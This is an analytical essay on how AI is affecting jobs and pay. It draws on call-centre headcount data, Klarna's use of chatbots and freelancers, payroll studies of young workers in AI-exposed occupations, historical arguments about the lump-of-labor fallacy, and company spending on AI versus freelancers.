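Call center employment has begun to shrink worldwide. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, puts headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only the last eight of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009.

The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but the timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. Comparing call centers with other office work in middle-income countries is more informative. Call center headcount there used to rise and fall with other office and administrative jobs. After ChatGPT came out, it stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing, so a general slump in office hiring can't explain the change.

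Rampell hopes that employers will move support staff into better work. In the middle-income countries, 10.8% of the call center workers who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success (looking after existing clients) or software and data. Median pay in those moves rose by 7% to 13%. Half of all those who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. So at most about one in nine job changers made the kind of move Rampell describes.

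These percentages leave out people who stopped working and include people who would have left anyway, since call center staff quit often. But the companies that run call centers are looking for savings. Revelio reports that the chief executive of TaskUs, one of these companies, thinks AI agents could cut support costs by 25% to 50%. If wages were the only cost, a 50% cut would mean k = 2, and the industry would have to handle twice as many requests to keep all its workers.

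The Philippines is the main counterexample. Its industry association says contact centers and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a 3.7% increase, and now employ 1.68 million. That category is broader than call centers, and the steepest fall in Revelio's data came after 2025. Work may also be moving to the Philippines from richer countries. The economist Emma Harrington, quoted in Fortune, thinks AI makes it easier to "trade labor" across borders by lowering language barriers. That would raise m for a call center in Manila partly by lowering it for one in Ohio.

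According to Punongbayan, the industry might have hired more people without AI, so the growth doesn't prove that AI has displaced nobody. The association has also cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to 2.14 million at best. Punongbayan thinks the cut partly corrects an overambitious goal, which would have needed growth of 9.6% a year.

### Klarna's two new agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, openly cut jobs by not replacing people who left. In 2024 it said its chatbot did the work of 700 human agents (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). That December it said it had hired nobody for a year.

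In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality", and he promised that customers would always be able to reach a human. The reversal was tiny, though people often cite it as proof that AI can't replace support staff. Klarna had taken on two freelance agents in a pilot that Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup", and a spokesperson said the company still wasn't replacing employees who left.

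Klarna was not restoring the old jobs either. According to The Independent, Klarna wants the freelancers eventually to replace the "few thousand human agents" it uses through outsourcing companies. Klarna did decide that human contact was worth paying for, much as Rampell imagines United Airlines doing. But it chose flexible freelancers for the work, and nothing in either account suggests that it moved displaced staff into those roles. The episode is also a year and a half old, and AI models have improved a great deal since then.

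### A gap among young workers that national totals hide

If employers shrink by hiring less, people looking for a first job lose the most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this effect in records from the payroll company ADP. They followed a fixed set of US firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

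From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In customer service, employment of older workers held steady or grew, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, which used the same payroll data. So experienced American support staff have not yet seen the "decimated" labor market that Rampell described to Stebbings.

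The gap arose because employers hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. The drop in hiring fits Clara Shih's account of taking down advertisements for entry-level jobs at Meta.

The researchers also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, which separates handing a task to AI from working on it with AI. Employment of young workers fell in jobs where people mostly hand tasks over, but showed no similar decline in jobs where AI mostly assists. This is some of the best evidence that whether AI replaces or augments workers matters for employment.

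The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. In the study's main comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees halves that to 9 points. Education could be a separate cause of the gap, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted schooling, or it could be part of how AI reduces employment, since AI is good at what colleges teach.

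The gap is also much smaller in a national Census survey, at 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. Results from the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in overall US employment or unemployment in a June 2026 assessment cited by the Straits Times. This is compatible with the Stanford result because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 19% shortfall among those workers is about 1% of total employment, which would be easy to miss in national figures.

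Two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, have produced a larger estimate. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, helped found the second of them. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies, a shortfall of about 4.5%. The researchers also attribute the gap to missing hires rather than layoffs. But they assume that growth would otherwise have continued at its 2005–2019 pace, and they say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. White-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, when few companies could have bought an AI agent to replace a worker.

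### David George's case against a "job apocalypse"

Rampell's colleague David George thinks that fears of mass unemployment rest on the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do (*The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, 2026). For AI to cause permanent mass unemployment, people would have to run out of things they want from one another, and no earlier technology has made that happen. Farming fell from about a third of US employment in the early 20th century to about 2% in 2017, while farm output nearly tripled. Workers moved into factories, shops, hospitals and offices that hardly anyone had foreseen.

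George has a good deal of historical support. Autor and Thompson report in *Beyond Job Displacement* that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in specialties that didn't exist in 1940. George concedes that some jobs will disappear, mentions the official forecast of a decline in customer service representatives, and accepts that demand for some products has a limit. His case against an apocalypse is his own, not Rampell's, but it is compatible with Rampell's gloomy forecast for customer support.

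The argument is weakest where it moves from new demand to new jobs for people. Farm workers moved into factory and office jobs that tractors couldn't do, but AI might do much of the new office work as well. Giving every customer an AI personal banker, as Rampell imagines, would meet an enormous new demand while employing almost nobody. George expects people to move up to "higher-order human work", but we can't tell from the farming example how much of that work will still need people.

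The new jobs also tend to go to different people. Autor and Thompson reject the lump-of-labor fallacy too, but point out that displaced factory workers rarely became computer programmers. In the Industrial Revolution, working-class living standards took five decades to begin rising.

George says that spreadsheets led to an "explosion of bookkeepers", but the figures George gives show about a million fewer bookkeepers and about 1.5 million more financial analysts. That is a net gain of half a million jobs, but it probably didn't help a bookkeeper without the training to become an analyst.

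### Three cents or thirty

In Rampell's example, a $20,000 product does an $80,000 job, so an employer pays 25 cents for AI in place of each dollar of wages. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) offers some evidence on what companies actually pay. Stevens works at Ramp, which handles companies' cards and bills, and used its records to track spending on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and on the AI providers OpenAI and Anthropic from 2021 to 2025.

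Stevens grouped companies by the share of their spending that went to these marketplaces just before ChatGPT appeared, then compared how the groups changed. Among companies that had spent at least three-quarters of their money there, each dollar cut from freelancers came with only three cents of additional AI spending. Among those that had spent between half and three-quarters, each dollar cut came with 30 cents. Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

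For an $80,000 job, those rates mean $2,400 or $24,000 of AI, so Rampell's $20,000 is plausible but near the top of the range. The comparison is imperfect because Stevens mostly measured what companies pay for AI models, while Rampell's figure is the price of a finished product that a software company builds on those models. If rivals can build the same product, its price should move toward the cost of the model.

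The estimates are rough. Stevens also reports that, at the most exposed companies, the share of spending on freelancers fell by 15 percentage points while the share on AI rose by 0.8. That works out at about five cents of AI spending for each dollar cut from freelancers, rather than three. Companies chosen because freelancers took up most of their budget in one quarter would probably have spent a smaller share on them later anyway. The figures also leave out spending on other AI providers and on any engineers hired to build in-house tools, so the full cost of replacing a freelancer is higher.

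Across all the companies, freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% of spending to 0.14%, while the two AI providers rose from zero to 2.85%. The AI share grew more than five times as much as the freelance share shrank, so most of the new AI spending can't have come from freelancers' pay. Companies may have spent some of it on work that nobody did before, as Rampell argues, and some on replacing employees.

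When an employer switches to AI, the software company receives only what the employer pays for the software. The employer can keep the savings as profit, cut prices or spend the money on something else, including other staff. At Rampell's price of 25 cents on the dollar, replacing $1 trillion of labor spending would bring software companies $250 billion. At three cents on the dollar, it would bring them $30 billion. Workers would lose $1 trillion in either case. The savings could pay for the new jobs George expects, but only if whoever gets the money spends it on things that people make or do.

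### Easy tasks, expert tasks and pay

For workers who keep their jobs, the effect on pay depends on which tasks AI automates. Autor and Thompson compare two clerical jobs that computers partly automated. Accounting clerks' wages rose 39% while their employment fell 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13% while their employment grew 175%.

Software took over the accounting clerks' easier tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left them with difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so it paid more. For inventory clerks, scanners and computer systems took over the expert work of tracking stock and calculating prices. That left mostly counting and shelving, which many more people could do, and the competition held wages down.

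Autor and Thompson found the same pattern beyond these two jobs, in a study of 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. They judged how expert each task was by how specialized the words in its description were. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread), its wages rose by 18% and its employment tended to fall.

If AI answers routine support questions and passes on the hard ones, employers will need fewer agents but may have to pay them more. If AI instead tells each agent what to say, newcomers can soon do the job as well as veterans, and experience will be worth less. The study of 5,000 support agents points toward the second outcome, because the least experienced agents gained the most from the assistant. Autor and Thompson warn that the stage in which AI assists workers may be short. In chess, teams of a human and a computer were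 briefly better than either alone, until adding a human no longer helped.

Higher pay for the remaining workers doesn't help those who left. George reports that US travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, while average weekly pay there has risen from 87% to 99% of the overall average. Part of that rise could have occurred without anyone getting a raise, if the lowest-paid workers left first.

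So far, AI has had little visible effect on pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only small differences in base salary between jobs more and less exposed to AI, even for young workers whose employment had fallen well behind. Their data leave out bonuses, overtime and commissions, and wages often take years to adjust.
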